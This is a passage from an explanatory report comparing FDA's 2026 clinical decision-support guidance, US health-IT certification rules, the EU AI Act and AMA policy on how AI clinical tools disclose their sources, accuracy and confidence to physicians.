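A large amount of training data doesn't make up for missing explanations. The FDA gives the example of software, trained on 100,000 cases, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The agency still considers it a medical device because professionals can't tell which information it used, whether the data resemble their own patients, or which factors most influenced its suggestions.

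### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, FDA replaced its 2022 guidance without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) compare the two versions in a law blog post, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, and consider the old disclosure recommendations almost impossible to meet. The new version asks developers to summarize the general approach in as much detail as suits the user, and advises them to put the most decision-relevant information first to avoid overloading the reader. It otherwise largely keeps the 2022 list of disclosures, and Gonzalez and Newberger describe no change on missing data.

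FDA also moved most of its discussion of urgent decisions from the third part of the test to the fourth. It reasons that a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The move changes little in practice because software for urgent decisions already failed the third part. For example, software that detects possible sepsis and raises an alarm was already a device and remains one. On 29 January, FDA issued a corrected version that, for consistency, deleted a reference to time-critical decisions.

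FDA's treatment of probabilities changed more. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a patient's risk of a specific disease failed the test. FDA has deleted that statement and now lists several risk scores among the products it does not intend to regulate. One predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software would need FDA review if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, and Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA does not say how long a prediction period must be to avoid review. These scores estimate what will happen to a patient, not the chance that an AI's answer is correct. Still, the old rule discouraged developers from showing some useful numbers. Under the new policy, clinicians may now see scores that nobody has properly validated. FDA can also withdraw the policy at any time.

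### Does being able to review lead to review?

The exemption makes most sense if professionals use the information they are given. FDA acknowledges automation bias in the guidance and says it increases when decisions are urgent. For other decisions, FDA simply states in its examples of acceptable software that the professional is expected to have enough time and training. But clinicians seem to rarely open sources, and in the dermatology experiment, cited passages still misled some physicians even though they had to assess every one.

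The fourth part of the law concerns the software's intended purpose, not what professionals actually do, so a developer can meet it without showing that anyone checks the sources. FDA says developers may sometimes need usability tests to find out whether their design meets this part. A useful test would plant errors in some answers and count how many physicians notice them, but FDA does not ask for one in its guidance.

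Urgency is also a crude measure of whether a professional has time to check. A family physician choosing an antibiotic may have only two minutes, though this is not an emergency.

The exemption also means that FDA does not test the software's accuracy before clinicians use it. Showing sources partly replaces that testing, even though a real source may not support the statement beside it. Physicians have always used textbooks and guideline databases without FDA approval, which is a reasonable argument for the exemption. But a physician who opens a guideline reads the original wording, whereas an AI answer is a paraphrase that may have lost a condition or a hedge. The argument is therefore stronger for a tool that shows the relevant passage than for one that only lists references.

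### Tools built into the health record

A second set of US rules applies to government-certified electronic health-record software. This software must support "source attributes", which are details of the decision-support tools supplied with it, according to *Decision support interventions* (2025) from ASTP/ONC, the federal health-technology office. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), a summary from the health-technology association HIMSS, lists attributes including the tool's developer, funding source, revision dates, intended use, unsuitable uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to provide them.

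Large language models probably count as "predictive" tools under these rules, according to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI*. But the rules cover them only if the developer of certified software supplies them and clinicians use them to support decisions. A physician who opens an independent answer tool in a web browser may therefore see none of this information.

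The term "source attributes" can also mislead, because the bibliographic citation on the list is for the tool itself, not for each statement it produces. A record system could meet the requirement and still display an antibiotic recommendation without naming the guideline behind it. The rules also allow developers to provide the information through a link, so clinicians may have to click to see it.

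The government has proposed revising these rules. The proposal, HTI-5, would eliminate 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven, according to a law firm's summary, Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). One of the seven is the decision-support criterion, which contains what the office calls the "AI model card" requirements. ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists the revision as taking effect on the date of a final rule, so the existing requirements stand until then. No final rule seems to have been issued yet. If the government drops the source attributes, hospitals could still ask for the same information in their contracts.

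### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems. A tool that answers clinicians' questions would usually count as high-risk only if it is a medical device that EU law requires an independent body to assess. A general reference tool may fall outside the high-risk category.

Article 13 of the Act requires a system to be transparent enough for the people and organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it when necessary. Article 15 requires developers to state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics they used to measure this.

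These duties leave developers a lot of freedom, so a developer could report 88% accuracy in the instructions and show nothing next to the advice on antibiotics. The trial with physicians trained in AI in Pakistan also suggests that awareness of automation bias may do little by itself to reduce it. However, the Act covers interpretation directly, whereas the US exemption depends on the opportunity to review.

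None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The National Law Review reports that the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products, including medical devices. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education.

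### Proposals on confidence and evidence

FDA has begun to consider confidence and conflicting evidence more directly. On 18 August 2026, it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) summarises ten areas in which developers might have to test their products. One covers calibration, uncertainty and deferring to a clinician, and under it false confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. Another covers whether answers stay the same when someone repeats or rewords a question.

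FDA would apply such tests to the finished product, not just the language model. This matters for source-linked answers because the document search can introduce an outdated guideline that the model would otherwise have ignored. But the tests would assess a tool's behaviour without setting rules for its display. A developer might pass by having the tool attribute each position in a disputed area to its source, without showing a percentage.

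FDA also proposes to look at an answer's substance when judging how strongly it directs someone towards an action, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. How strict the testing is would depend on how directive the answer is and how much harm it could do if wrong. By that logic, advice on a steroid cream for poison ivy would need less evidence than advice on adjusting insulin, even if the same model produced both.

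The paper may have no effect on many of the tools clinicians use. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA does not specify which generative AI functions are devices, and that formal policy could take months or years. The comment period closed on 19 October. FDA received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

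The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies on AI and evidence at its annual meeting in June 2026. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the AMA will promote enough transparency for physicians to make sound decisions. Depending on the tool, this "may include information such as the grading of medical evidence". The AMA also plans to work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for attributing evidence to sources, but neither commitment requires developers to show anything.

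The AMA is more demanding when insurers use AI to refuse payment for care. It will campaign for laws requiring insurers to give physicians and patients the specific clinical logic, the evidence sources and the tool's version history. It also wants audits at least once a year and whenever the model or the relevant guidelines change materially. Physicians could use the same information about the tools that advise them. A version history might have shown whether a change to OpenEvidence's search explained the longer reference list in the librarians' second test.
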